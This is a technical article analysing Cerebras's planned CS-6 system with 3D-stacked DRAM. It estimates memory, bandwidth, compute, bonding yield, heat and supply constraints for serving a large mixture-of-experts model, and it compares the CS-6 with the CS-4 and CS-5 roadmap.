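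Some customers will pay a lot for speed. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was initially 2.5 times as fast, and that this faster version accounted for 80 percent of their firm's AI spending in April. Cerebras could charge a similar premium, but it would need enough of these customers at all hours, because owning 59 wafers costs the same whether they are handling ten requests at once or 185.

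## What stacked DRAM would change in the CS-6

Running Kimi K3 on six wafers instead of 59 would leave an operator with far less idle equipment to pay for in quiet hours. Cerebras is aiming for roughly that reduction with the CS-6 but has explained very little about how the machine will achieve it.

### What Cerebras has disclosed

The CS-6, which Cerebras began developing in 2024, will connect the wafer's SRAM and cores to 3D-stacked DRAM through "ultra-high-bandwidth connections". Each system would hold more of a model, so a customer would need fewer systems. The company expects ultrafast inference "in an order-of-magnitude smaller system footprint".

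Cerebras has not disclosed the date, capacity or bandwidth, how many layers of DRAM it will stack, which manufacturing processes it will use or who will supply the DRAM. It also has not given a baseline for the footprint comparison, which could be with the CS-4 or the CS-5 and could assume a few users or hundreds.

In May, Xie and colleagues reported that Cerebras had shown a concept for hybrid-bonding a whole DRAM wafer to the WSE. Cerebras did not say in August whether the CS-6 will be built this way.

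### Conflicting accounts of the talk

Press reports from Hot Chips differ on what the DRAM is for. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras will stack it on the existing kind of wafer, which holds logic and SRAM, and that this will reduce the chip's overall area. It suggests that Cerebras might then produce more WSEs. ServeTheHome describes smaller processors with about as much memory as the largest SRAM-only ones. It also infers that Cerebras will cut the SRAM on each wafer to make room for more compute, but warns that the company gave little detail.

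In a third version, Cerebras is adding SRAM. Gear Live attributes this version to the technology site Wccftech and points out that Cerebras's own post describes DRAM. Stacked SRAM is possible in principle, but it would not give a tenfold reduction. A second wafer covered entirely in SRAM would hold about 88 gigabytes at today's density, bringing the total to 132 gigabytes. Kimi K3 and the caches for 185 long requests would then need about 17 wafers, a 3.5-fold reduction from today.

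Daily News' *Cerebras Unveils CS-6 Roadmap with 3D Wafer-Scale Stacking and Integrated DRAM* (2026) reports that the system's footprint will shrink by 5 to 10 times. It gives no source for the range, and Cerebras's post has only the phrase "order-of-magnitude".

The accounts also differ on what gets smaller. The most natural reading is that the cluster shrinks, since Cerebras attributes the smaller footprint to fitting more of the model on each system. For Kimi K3, 20 racks would become two, if a CS-6 rack still holds three wafers. The silicon wafer will stay at 300 millimetres. The chip cannot shrink tenfold either, because it would then cover only about eight of its present 84 fields and would no longer be wafer-scale.

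Cerebras could still shrink the chip modestly, but that alone would not produce more chips, because each wafer makes one WSE and getting two would mean cutting the chip to about half its present size. The benefit that Tom's Hardware describes could still come without any change to the chip. If each copy of a model needed a tenth as many WSEs, the same supply of processor wafers would support ten times as many copies, though Cerebras would also need DRAM wafers.

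ServeTheHome's inference about SRAM is harder to judge. Removing half of the SRAM would make room for about 450,000 more cores at today's density, a 50% increase over the WSE-3T. Each core would then have about 16 kilobytes of SRAM instead of 49. Cerebras neither confirms nor rules out this change in its post, but there is good reason to consider it because a wafer that holds ten times as much of a model also has to do ten times as much of the model's arithmetic.

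### How much memory the claim implies

Cerebras has published no capacity, but Kimi K3 gives a way to estimate one. Chieng puts its weights at 1.5 terabytes. Spread over six wafers, they would need:

**1.5 TB ÷ 6 = 250 GB per wafer**

That leaves no room for requests. On 59 wafers, the caches of the full-attention layers can take up 24 × 28 = 672 gigabytes, enough for 185 requests of 262,144 tokens. The fixed-size records of the other layers add about 80 gigabytes. The table gives the total memory, SRAM and DRAM combined, that each wafer would need to support the same requests.

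| Reduction in footprint | Wafers | Weights per wafer | Weights and caches per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12 | 125 GB | 188 GB |
| 10 times | 6 | 250 GB | 375 GB |

A wafer with 375 gigabytes would have 8.5 times the memory of a WSE-3T. The ratio is less than ten because a larger memory would eliminate most of the unused space on the linear-attention wafers.

This is a modest target for DRAM. Davies and colleagues modelled 40 gigabytes of stacked DRAM on a processor of about 800 square millimetres. At the same density, a stack covering the whole WSE would hold about 2.3 terabytes, enough to fit all of Kimi K3 and the 185 requests on one wafer. Cerebras may be planning for less dense memory, or it may need several wafers for their bandwidth and arithmetic. Either way, the order-of-magnitude claim looks plausible for capacity, but speed is harder to achieve.

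### What could stay in SRAM

A CS-6 would have a small, very fast SRAM and a large, slower DRAM, and its software would have to divide data between them. The best candidates for SRAM are the data used to process every token.

Each expert in Kimi K3 has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, or 33 million weights in all, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts account for about 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. A token uses 16 experts per layer, or 49 billion weights. The other 55 billion of the model's 104 billion active weights are the same for every token and belong mainly to the attention mechanism and two shared experts per layer.

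These always-used weights take up a disproportionate amount of space because Moonshot compresses only the 896 selectable experts to 4 bits. At 16 bits each, the 55 billion always-used weights need about 110 gigabytes. The file sizes listed on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, support this estimate. They total 1.56 terabytes, of which the experts should account for 1.45 terabytes, leaving 0.11 terabytes for everything else.

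Six wafers with 44 gigabytes of SRAM each could keep all the always-used weights in SRAM and still have about 150 of their 264 gigabytes left for caches and working space. If Cerebras halved the SRAM, as ServeTheHome's reading would allow, the same weights would fill more than four fifths of what remained.

The 1.45 terabytes of experts would have to go in DRAM. Less than 2 percent of them are in use for any one token, but the wafer can't predict far in advance which ones it will need. In each layer, a small part of the model called the router picks the 16 experts only after the attention step has finished. The wafer could fetch predictable data early, while it is calculating something else, but it can't fetch experts until the router has picked them. It therefore has to wait unless it has another request to work on.

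KV caches could go in either SRAM or DRAM. Kimi K3's full-attention layers are unusually well suited to DRAM because 96 heads use the same stored list for each token. By a rough count, each byte of cache takes part in about 360 operations. A WSE-3T can perform 31 quadrillion operations per second, so it would need to read only about 86 terabytes of cache per second to keep its cores busy. Its SRAM supplies 500 times that. Moving the caches to DRAM would slow down a model more if it stores separate keys and values for each head.

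### Why position matters

A WSE core now reads directly only from its own 49 kilobytes of SRAM, and all other data reaches it over the wafer's wiring. Stacked DRAM would give each core a much larger store nearby, about 417 kilobytes if 375 gigabytes were divided equally among 900,000 cores. But the DRAM would be fast only if data could come straight down to the cores that use it.

Sending it sideways would quickly exhaust the wiring. The 53.5 petabytes per second that Cerebras quotes for the WSE-3T works out at about 21 bytes per core per clock tick, so it appears to be the sum of all the short links between neighbouring cores. A byte that travels past 600 cores uses about 600 of those links. On a square grid of 900,000 cores, two randomly chosen cores are on average about 630 steps apart, so:

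**53.5 PB/s ÷ 630 ≈ 85 TB/s**

If every byte from the DRAM had to go to a random core, the wiring between cores could carry no more than about 85 terabytes per second, even with perfectly balanced traffic, and any DRAM bandwidth above that would go unused. The chip could avoid this limit by sending weights straight down to the cores below and activations sideways between cores, since each list of one token's activations in Kimi K3 takes up only 14 kilobytes.

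The bandwidth available to a single token would also depend on how Cerebras lays out the layers. Chieng explains that Cerebras's software assigns layers to regions of a wafer. With six wafers, each would hold about 15.5 layers. If every layer kept its own region, a token could use only the DRAM above the region of the layer processing it, or about one fifteenth of the wafer's bandwidth at a time. To give a single token the wafer's full bandwidth, Cerebras would have to spread each layer across the whole wafer and run the layers one after another on the same cores.

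It would also have to spread out the experts. If each expert were stored in one spot, the 16 in use would occupy a tiny part of the DRAM and the rest would sit idle. An expert takes up about 17.5 megabytes, so dividing it evenly among all the cores would give each core less than 20 bytes. DRAM normally delivers data in blocks of 32 bytes or more, so reading such small slices would be inefficient. A practical layout would probably divide each expert among groups of cores and accept some imbalance.

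### The bandwidth needed for one user

With two memories, the formula for the minimum time per token gains a second term:

**time per token ≥ bytes from SRAM / SRAM bandwidth + bytes from DRAM / DRAM bandwidth**

This assumes the wafer reads from one memory and then the other. If it could read from both at once, the larger term would set the limit. The bandwidth is that of one wafer, even if the model occupies six, because a token passes through the wafers one at a time.

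Suppose that the always-used weights are in SRAM and the experts are in DRAM, and that the DRAM delivers 100 terabytes per second. That is a round number, not a Cerebras figure, though a headline on Tom's Hardware gives the same bandwidth for a card from the chip start-up d-Matrix. Then:

**SRAM: 110 GB ÷ 43,200 TB/s ≈ 2.5 microseconds**

**DRAM: 26 GB ÷ 100 TB/s = 260 microseconds**

The DRAM supplies less than a fifth of the bytes but takes about 99 percent of the time. The speed of a two-level machine therefore depends almost entirely on how much it reads from DRAM and how fast.

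The table reverses the calculation and gives the DRAM bandwidth each wafer would need. Cerebras says the CS-4 will serve models of this size at no less than 1,000 tokens per second, and its target for the CS-5 is 5,000. The table's figures are for one user with a short text, so they leave out the KV cache.

| Read from DRAM for each token | Amount | For 1,000 tokens/s | For 5,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
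| All active weights, as Moonshot published them | 137 GB | 137 TB/s | 683 TB/s |
| All active weights, at 4 bits each | 52 GB | 52 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Only the selected experts | 26 GB | 26 TB/s | 129 TB/s |

Keeping the always-used weights in SRAM cuts the required bandwidth by a factor of five, compared with reading the published weights entirely from DRAM. This is the best argument against removing much of the SRAM. Compressing those weights to 4 bits would help too, but might make the model less accurate.

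A long text raises the figures slightly. At 262,144 tokens, reading a request's cache and fixed-size records adds about 4 gigabytes per token, which raises the figures in the last row to 30 and 150 terabytes per second.

Stacked DRAM would also save time between wafers. Hops take 118 microseconds in a pass through 59 wafers, but only 12 in a pass through six. At 5,000 tokens per second, each token has 200 microseconds, so without speculative decoding the hops in the present 59-wafer layout would use more than half of that time. With six wafers, the slower memory could take about 106 microseconds longer per pass than SRAM before a user lost any speed.

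Speculative decoding, which tripled vLLM's speed on GPUs, would help less on a CS-6 and could make the DRAM bottleneck worse. When the model checks eight tokens at once, as in vLLM's setup, it reads the always-used weights once for all eight, but it selects experts separately for each token. If the selections are independent, the eight tokens need about 120 different experts per layer, and the wafer would read 194 gigabytes of experts per pass. A pass yields 4.73 tokens on coding tasks, so that is 41 gigabytes per token, compared with 26 without speculative decoding. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, which would reduce the extra reads.

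### More users need more bandwidth

Batching has the same problem. When a wafer processes n tokens together, one from each of n requests, the expected number of different experts it needs in a layer is:

**896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)ⁿ)**

This calculation assumes that the router picks experts independently for each request and is equally likely to pick any expert. The next table applies the calculation to six wafers, with the experts and caches in DRAM and every request at 262,144 tokens. The wafers work at the same time, each on a different group of requests.

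| Requests per group | Requests in progress | Experts used per layer | DRAM bandwidth for 1,000 tokens/s each | For 5,000 tokens/s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 30 TB/s | 150 TB/s |
| 8 | 48 | 120 | 227 TB/s | 1,130 TB/s |
| 31 | 186 | 384 | 745 TB/s | 3,720 TB/s |

Going from 6 requests to 186 raises the required bandwidth 25-fold. Most of the increase comes from the experts, which reach 619 gigabytes per step, compared with 126 gigabytes for the caches. Shorter conversations would help only a little because they shrink only the caches. Existing stacked-memory products have bandwidth comparable to what a single user would need for 5,000 tokens per second, but serving as many requests as the 59 wafers can hold would take far more.

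The published figures for stacked DRAM vary too widely to settle whether the CS-6 could manage this. At the ratio of bandwidth to capacity reported for SeDRAM, the hybrid-bonded memory mentioned earlier, 375 gigabytes would deliver about 100 terabytes per second. In the 186-request case, each user would get about 137 tokens per second, hardly more than the 118 that vLLM measured on 16 GPUs, although vLLM was serving only one user. The design that Davies and colleagues modelled would deliver about 1,730 terabytes per second if it covered the whole WSE, enough to give each of the 186 requests 2,300 tokens per second. Under heavy load, the CS-6 could be slower than the CS-4 or much faster, depending on which of these designs Cerebras's DRAM resembles.

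### Fewer wafers also means fewer cores

Even with enough bandwidth, six wafers like the WSE-3T could not do the work of 59. Applying Kimi K3's active weights to a token takes about 0.2 trillion operations. At 262,144 tokens of context, attention in the 24 full-attention layers takes roughly another 1.3 trillion, because each of the 96 heads has to compare the new token with all the earlier ones. Six WSE-3Ts can perform about 188 quadrillion operations per second, so their limit is:

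**188 quadrillion ÷ 1.5 trillion ≈ 125,000 tokens per second**

That is about 670 tokens per second for each of 186 requests, however fast the DRAM is. For the present 59-wafer layout, where the full-attention wafers are the bottleneck, the same arithmetic gives a limit of nearly 3,000 tokens per second for each of 185 requests. To match that, each CS-6 wafer would need about 4.5 times the computing power of a WSE-3T. Some of the increase could come from newer manufacturing processes, and some from replacing SRAM with cores, as ServeTheHome suggests.

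Shorter requests would make the limit much less restrictive. At 64,000 tokens, the average length Cerebras designed its service around, attention needs about a quarter as many operations, so six WSE-3Ts could give each of the 186 users nearly 1,900 tokens per second.

So an "order-of-magnitude smaller" footprint could mean that running a model takes at least six wafers instead of 59, or that six wafers can do the work of 59. The first mainly requires memory capacity, which DRAM has in abundance, and would make the largest models affordable for customers who don't have hundreds of simultaneous users. The second would also require much more computing power and far more DRAM bandwidth. Cerebras's promise of "bringing ultrafast AI speeds to everyone" fits the first meaning better, but the company has not said which it means.

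## Bonding DRAM to a whole wafer: manufacture, heat and supply

Cerebras has to attach DRAM to a chip 215 millimetres wide, and it has not said how. The best clue is still the concept that Xie and colleagues reported in May, in which a whole DRAM wafer is hybrid-bonded to the WSE. Manufacturers already use wafer-on-wafer bonding for camera sensors and flash memory, but they cut the joined wafers into small chips afterwards, whereas Cerebras would leave them whole.

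### Joining two wafers

Each wafer arrives with its transistors finished and several layers of copper wiring above them. *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* (Patel, Xie and Koch, 2024) describes how the manufacturer then adds a bonding layer on top, which is an insulating film with small copper pads set into it. Polishing brings the film's roughness below 0.5 nanometres and the copper's below 1 nanometre. It also leaves the pads about 5 nanometres lower than the film, so that the insulating surfaces touch first. If the pads are too low, the copper may not join properly.

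A nitrogen plasma then activates both surfaces, which makes them attract water and helps them stick together at room temperature. A final wash removes dust. Solder bumps leave a gap where some particles can fit, but hybrid bonding leaves no gap. According to Patel and colleagues, a particle 1 micrometre high leaves an unbonded area 10 millimetres across.

The bonding machine aligns the wafers by finding marks on each with a pair of cameras and moving the wafers sideways while they are less than 50 micrometres apart. The best machines are accurate to within 50 nanometres. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so if one wafer were 1 °C warmer than the other, pads that matched at the centre of the WSE would be about 280 nanometres out of line at its edges. Pads spaced 3 micrometres apart could probably still connect, but the misalignment would use up much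 of the tolerance.

Next, the machine brings the wafers into contact. They usually touch at one point first, often the centre, and the joined area spreads outwards as the surfaces pull each other together. The moving front, called the bond wave, bends the wafers slightly, which can stretch one relative to the other or leave unbonded pockets, especially near the rim. A maker of camera sensors would lose a few chips there, but Cerebras has to keep the WSE's corners, which reach almost to the rim.

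The first bond is weak and, according to Patel and colleagues, forms under light pressure in about 20 minutes. They say the manufacturer can inspect it with sound waves and redo it if the alignment is poor. The manufacturer then makes the bond permanent by annealing, or heating the pair to a few hundred degrees. Heat expands the copper pads more than the insulator around them, so the pads close the tiny gap between them and fuse.

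The back of a wafer is bare silicon, so power or signals that have to pass through the wafer need vertical copper connections called through-silicon vias. To make them, the manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper, then thins the wafer from behind until the copper shows. In *BBCube 3D*, Chujo, Ryoson and colleagues propose a variant for stacks of DRAM. They would thin each wafer to about 10 micrometres and make the vias after bonding. They would also bond the wafers with an adhesive instead of using hybrid bonding, because the adhesive absorbs small particles and doesn't need such fine polishing. Repeating these steps adds layers.

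### What DRAM on logic has achieved

Hybrid bonding with pads 3 micrometres apart provides 110,000 connections per square millimetre, according to *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026). Powerchip, a Taiwanese chipmaker that offers to bond DRAM wafers to logic wafers, is aiming for closer spacing (Larsen and Chang, 2023, *Upgrading 3DIC Packaging for Faster AI Inference with PSMC*). At 110,000 per square millimetre, the WSE would have about 5 billion connections, or 5,600 per core.

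The SeDRAM device mentioned earlier shows how such connections work in practice. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding*, give these results for it:

| | HBM3 stack | SeDRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 192 gigabits | 4 gigabits |
| Data lines | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Speed of each line | 7,168 megabits/s | 266 megabits/s |
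| Total bandwidth | 896 GB/s | 136 GB/s |
| Bandwidth per gigabit | 4.7 GB/s | 34 GB/s |
| Energy per bit, with GDDR6 graphics memory at 100% | 53% | 12% |

SeDRAM's lines are slow, but it has many of them for its size, and they are short enough to work without the large driver circuits that HBM uses. If a WSE used the same approach, a tenth of its 5 billion connections running at SeDRAM's speed would deliver about 17,000 terabytes per second, more than four times the highest requirement calculated earlier for Kimi K3. The DRAM cells or the power supply will therefore probably limit bandwidth before the connections do.

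The device holds only half a gigabyte, however. A larger chip that Wang and colleagues cite combines 384 cores with 48 gigabits (6 gigabytes) of bonded DRAM and reaches 1,596 gigabytes per second. They also cite a 2022 device with a density of 64 megabits per square millimetre. At that density, one layer of DRAM over the whole WSE would hold:

**46,225 mm² × 64 megabits/mm² ≈ 3 million megabits ≈ 370 GB**

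This is close to the earlier estimate of 375 gigabytes per wafer for running Kimi K3, including caches, on six wafers. Cerebras might therefore need only one layer of DRAM, although it has promised "3D-stacked DRAM" without saying how many layers. A single layer would be much easier to cool and to make without faults than the four or eight in many published designs.

### Yield when nobody cuts the wafer

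Ordinary wafer-on-wafer bonding already wastes some good silicon, because the manufacturer can't pick out the good chips before bonding and some of them end up joined to bad ones. Patel and colleagues say this is why companies mostly use the method for small chips with few defects.

Suppose that each wafer has 0.1 serious defects per square centimetre, scattered at random. This is an illustrative figure, not one from Cerebras or its suppliers. The chance that an area of A square centimetres has no defect is then:

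**e^(−0.1 × A)**

A chip of 1 square centimetre has a 90 percent chance of having no defects, and two such chips bonded together have an 82 percent chance. The WSE covers 462 square centimetres and would have about 46 defects, so the chance of a perfect one is about 1 in 100 billion billion. A DRAM layer with the same defect rate would bring the total to 92, and the finished stack would have to work despite them.

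Cerebras already limits the damage from defects on the processor by making the cores tiny. One core with its SRAM occupies about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 small defects should disable only about 46 of the 970,000 cores. The design also has 70,000 spare cores. Pal, Alam and colleagues note in *I/O Architecture, Substrate Design, and Bonding Process* that it has redundant links, and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that it has spare memory cells.

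The same approach suits DRAM. Memory makers routinely build in spare rows and columns of cells to replace faulty ones. Even without spares, a defect would remove little capacity if the system could switch off the block around it. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) describes a design with 80-megabyte DRAM blocks. A 370-gigabyte layer would have about 4,600 blocks of that size, so 46 defects would disable at most about 1 percent of it.

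Faults in the bond could be more serious. An unbonded circle 10 millimetres across, which a single particle can cause, would cut off about 630 megabytes of DRAM from some 1,650 cores. Those cores would all be in one place, so any data they needed from DRAM would have to come across the chip from other areas. If the processor also received its power through the DRAM, those cores would lose power too.

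Cerebras now changes the upper layers of wiring for each batch, but that wouldn't help with these gaps because the wiring is finished before the wafers are bonded. A CS-6 wafer would need connections that Cerebras could reconfigure after bonding, or software that skips the affected cores.

Bonding individual DRAM chips to the WSE would avoid some of this waste, because the manufacturer could test them first. Pal and colleagues propose assembling a whole wafer-sized processor from small, tested chips on a silicon wafer that contains only wiring. But Patel and colleagues say that placing chips one at a time creates more dust and is less accurate than joining whole wafers. If Cerebras placed one DRAM chip on each of the WSE's 84 fields and each placement had a 99 percent chance of success, only 43 percent of wafers would have no bad placements. Cerebras's promise of "stacking DRAM at wafer-scale"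 could mean bonding individual chips or whole wafers.

### Power on one face, cooling on the other

The processor already produces a lot of heat. Xie and colleagues put the CS-3's wafer at about 25 kilowatts. Their estimate for a CS-4 rack, 125 to 135 kilowatts, comes to about 42 to 45 kilowatts for each of its three wafers. Dividing by the chip's area gives:

**CS-3: 25,000 W ÷ 462 cm² ≈ 54 W/cm²**

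**CS-4: 42,000–45,000 W ÷ 462 cm² ≈ 90–97 W/cm²**

The CS-4 figures are slightly too high for the wafer alone, because the rack's power also covers losses in the power supplies and other components.

Cerebras uses one face of the wafer for power and the other for cooling. Xie and colleagues describe the CS-4's wafer as standing upright, with the power modules in front of it and the cooling behind. A layer of DRAM has to go on one of these faces, and Cerebras hasn't said which. ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware both report that it will go on top, but on an upright wafer "on top" could mean either face.

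According to Chujo and colleagues, placing memory between the processor and the cooling makes power delivery easy but cooling difficult, while placing it on the power side has the opposite effect. The start-up d-Matrix has chosen the power side for its Raptor chip, with the DRAM beneath the logic (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*).

The DRAM would have to carry all of the wafer's supply current. The CS-3 supplies its wafer at about 1 volt, and Cerebras says the CS-4 uses almost the same voltage, so 45 kilowatts means about 45,000 amperes, or nearly 1 ampere for every square millimetre. This current would flow through vias in the DRAM, and their resistance would lower the voltage.

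Chujo and colleagues calculated this drop for a small 45-watt processor on eight layers of DRAM. It was 65 millivolts with conventional vias and 2.9 with their own, which are shorter and closer together. The CS-4 draws nearly twice as much current per unit of area, so its drop would be about 120 millivolts with conventional vias, a serious loss from a 1-volt supply, or 5 with theirs. The drop across a single layer of DRAM would be much smaller, so this arrangement looks practical if the vias are dense enough. However, the vias would take up space that could otherwise hold memory.

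If the DRAM were on the wafer's cooling side, the heat would have to pass through it. The resulting temperature rise would depend on the number of layers and how the manufacturer joins them. Based on Chujo and colleagues' thermal resistances, the CS-4's heat would raise the temperature by about 17 °C for each layer joined with solder bumps, but by only about 0.2 °C for each layer in their design. The rise would be larger above the busiest cores because heat isn't spread evenly.

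*Upright DRAM on Logic* (Long, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of tall HBM stacks on top of a processor. With the processor producing 90 watts per square centimetre, close to the CS-4's level, the researchers found no workable design with 256 gibibytes (275 gigabytes) of HBM. They found one at 120 watts per square centimetre with half the required capacity, but heat limited its bandwidth to 3.1 terabytes per second, compared with 14.9 for HBM beside the processor. The CS-6 could spread its memory over 70 times the area of the simulated processor, which covers only 660 square millimetres, so these results provide little evidence about how a single thin layer would perform.

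The DRAM would also produce heat. At 0.88 picojoules per bit, the upper end of the range in the *Full-Stack* paper, reading 100 terabytes per second would take about 700 watts, less than 2 percent of the CS-4 wafer's power. Reading 3,720 terabytes per second, the rate calculated earlier for 186 long requests at 5,000 tokens per second each, would take 26 kilowatts, as much as a whole CS-3 wafer. A CS-6 serving many long requests at very high speed would therefore need much more cooling, even if its processor used no more power.

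### What heat does to DRAM

A DRAM cell stores a bit as a charge that slowly leaks away, so the memory has to keep reading its contents and writing them back, a process called refresh. Charge leaks faster at higher temperatures. The standard interval between refreshes is 64 milliseconds up to 85 °C and halves for every further 10 °C, according to *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025).

DRAM can't deliver data from the cells it is refreshing. In the design that Long and colleagues simulated, refresh blocks each channel 9 percent of the time below 85 °C. The table combines their figure with the halving rule:

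| DRAM temperature | Refresh interval | Time lost to refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85 °C | 64 ms | 9% |
| 95 °C | 32 ms | 18% |
| 105 °C | 16 ms | 36% |
| 115 °C | 8 ms | 72% |

A design that refreshes a few blocks at a time while reading from the others could hide some of this loss. Even so, DRAM on a processor works best if the processor stays below about 85 °C, because the two will be at nearly the same temperature.

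Simulations differ on whether that is possible. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* reports a peak temperature below 75 °C for a processor with four layers of DRAM. But by the paper's energy figures, the processor's arithmetic and memory reads would produce only about 26 watts per square centimetre, less than a third of the CS-4's level. Chujo and colleagues suggest that their stack could support about 423 watts on an area the size of one lithography field, or about 49 watts per square centimetre, and still keep the DRAM within 85 °C. That is slightly less than the level of the CS-3's wafer and about half that of the CS-4's.

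*Tasa* simulated four layers of DRAM on a 48-core processor running a language model. The processor peaked at 89 °C, and the DRAM layers ranged from 83 to 86 °C. (The paper labels its temperatures as degrees Celsius, but values around 360 only make sense as kelvins.) Increasing the number of cores from 24 to 72 raised the peak temperature by 23 °C, compared with 15 °C without stacked memory. Larsen and Chang, who work for a design-software company and for Powerchip, give a higher figure of 110 °C for DRAM on a processor, but do not say how much power they assumed.

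Cerebras has the advantage of colder water than most of these designs. Xie and colleagues report that water enters the CS-3's cooling system at about 21 °C, while Nvidia's racks accept water at up to 45 °C, the temperature that Long and colleagues assumed. The colder water gives Cerebras another 24 °C of allowable temperature rise, but Cerebras has to run a large chiller plant to supply it. If the CS-6 depended on water this cold, customers would need chillers too, which would make it harder to bring the system "to everyone".

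### Can Cerebras make it work?

Xie and colleagues doubt the timing and feasibility of bonding a DRAM wafer to the WSE, citing "thermo-mechanical and bond-wave challenges". They accept that wafer-on-wafer bonding is established, but point out that nobody has established it for wafers kept whole as a single chip.

Cerebras has solved related problems before. The wafer and the circuit board behind it expand by different amounts as they heat up, enough to crack a conventional package at this size. Cerebras put a flexible connector between them and pressed a polished copper cooling plate against the wafer's other face, so that the plate and the silicon can slide past each other. For the CS-4, it moved the power converters to within 0.5 millimetres of the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres in typical GPU systems. ServeTheHome reports that the new design also doubles the cooling and uses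 half as many components.

This record is good evidence that Cerebras can power and cool an unusual stack, but weaker evidence that it can bond one. The company has handled uneven expansion by letting the parts move, whereas hybrid bonding holds them rigidly together. Two silicon wafers at the same temperature expand equally, which removes the largest source of strain, but each carries different layers of metal and insulation, which can bend it in different ways. Cutting a bonded pair into chips relieves some of that stress. The CS-6's wafers would stay whole and have to withstand it through years of heating and cooling.

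Cerebras would probably also depend more on partners. It assembles and packages its present wafers itself, but Patel and colleagues explain that hybrid bonding needs air as clean as a chip factory's and equipment that packaging companies have traditionally not used. TSMC or another chipmaker would probably have to bond the wafers, which would come from two manufacturers.

The optical wafer mentioned earlier needs the same skill, because the plan is to hybrid-bond it to the WSE, Xie and colleagues report. In April 2025, Cerebras and the Canadian company Ranovus won a $45 million contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to connect wafer-sized chips with light (Data Center Dynamics' *Cerebras and Ranovus receive $45m DARPA contract to solve compute bottleneck*). Ranovus's chief executive says the optical wafer would reach connections in the middle of the WSE and carry about 100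 times as much data as today's optical links of 1.6 terabits per second (Converge Digest's *Wafer-Scale CPO + Wafer-Scale AI Computing*). That would be about 20 terabytes per second, or 67 times the CS-4's external bandwidth.

The optical wafer's components work properly only within a limited range of temperatures, yet they would sit directly against a hot processor, and each optical fibre has to line up precisely. Cerebras says it wants the optical wafer for scientific computing, not language models, and its description of the CS-6 doesn't mention one. What Cerebras learns about bonding in either project could help with the other. Combining the DRAM and optical wafers in one machine would be harder, because both would have to fit between the power supply and the cooling.

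### A processor that depends on DRAM supply

Until now, Cerebras has been partly protected from the memory shortage of 2026 because its wafers contain only SRAM. But the shortage has affected the CS-3's companion server, which has 6 terabytes of DRAM. Xie and colleagues raised their estimate of the cost of parts for a CS-3 and its server from $350,000 to $450,000 because of higher memory prices. If the whole increase came from those 6 terabytes, the price per gigabyte rose by about $17.

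The same increase on 370 gigabytes of stacked DRAM would add only about $6,300 per wafer. Even if specially made DRAM cost several times as much as ordinary DRAM, it would be a small part of the system's price. Availability is a greater risk. Cerebras can make a WSE today without buying any DRAM, but it couldn't finish a CS-6 processor until the DRAM wafer arrived.

Cerebras would need few DRAM wafers by the memory industry's standards. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras between 2026 and 2028. If a CS-6 wafer used 45 kilowatts, a contract of that size would need about 17,000 DRAM wafers for each layer of memory, while the industry processes more than a million wafers a month. But manufacturers that can already sell everything they make may not want a small order for a custom product. Capacity for some production steps could also be scarce. In early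 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that making through-silicon vias was limiting HBM output, and stacked DRAM may need these vias too.

Smaller companies may be more willing to take such orders. Besides Powerchip, there is PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya. It plans to ship DRAM for hybrid bonding to processors in 2027, though mainly for devices outside data centres (Downing, 2026, *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*). Any supplier will have to place the DRAM's copper pads exactly where the WSE's are, so Cerebras couldn't quickly replace one that fell behind.

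## The roadmap from CS-4 in 2026 through CS-5 in 2027 to CS-6

Cerebras plans to sell two systems before the CS-6, which will add stacked DRAM. The CS-4 puts an existing wafer in a new rack, and the CS-5 will use a new wafer.

| | CS-4 | CS-5 | CS-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Introduced in August 2026 | Production planned for early summer 2027 | No date |
| Wafer | WSE-3T | New design, called WSE-5 | Newer design, unnamed |
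| Memory on the wafer | 44 GB of SRAM | SRAM, capacity undisclosed | SRAM and stacked DRAM, capacities undisclosed |

### A rack for several generations

Cerebras calls the CS-4's rack Nexus and intends to reuse it. The rack holds three wafers, one more than a CS-3 rack. Each wafer sits at the back in a removable unit called a backpack, which has its own power, cooling and network connections. The front holds the power supplies, up to 30 for each backpack. A data centre can install the front first and slide in the backpacks when they arrive. Cerebras says technicians can replace a backpack without draining the cooling system. Xie and colleagues add that customers can upgrade the network module without a new chassis.

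ServeTheHome reports that the CS-5 and CS-6 will both use Nexus. Nexus's electrical system seems able to support wafers that draw more power than the CS-4's. A CS-4 wafer draws 45 kilowatts through 30 power supplies, an average of 1.5 kilowatts each, while each supply's circuit breaker would allow about 8 kilowatts. However, some of the supplies are spares, and Cerebras hasn't published the supplies' ratings.

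In its launch announcement, *Cerebras Unveils CS-4* (2026), Cerebras promises up to twice the speed of the CS-3 and up to ten times the throughput per watt. The doubled clock explains the higher speed, but the tenfold gain is harder to explain because Xie and colleagues expect performance per watt to improve slightly at best. Cerebras may be comparing the two machines at the same high speed per user. Near its top speed, a CS-3 can serve very few people at once, while a CS-4 can serve more because it is running well below its own top speed. If so, customers who accept slower output would gain much less than tenfold.

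### What Cerebras is aiming for with the CS-5

Cerebras has set these targets for the CS-5:

- up to 10,000 output tokens per second for each user of smaller open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B
- up to 5,000 on the largest models, such as Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol
- 3 million tokens per second per megawatt on those largest models
- support for models with more than 50 trillion weights at "interactive speeds"

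The company doesn't say how long the requests would be, how many users would share the machine or how much it expects from speculative decoding.

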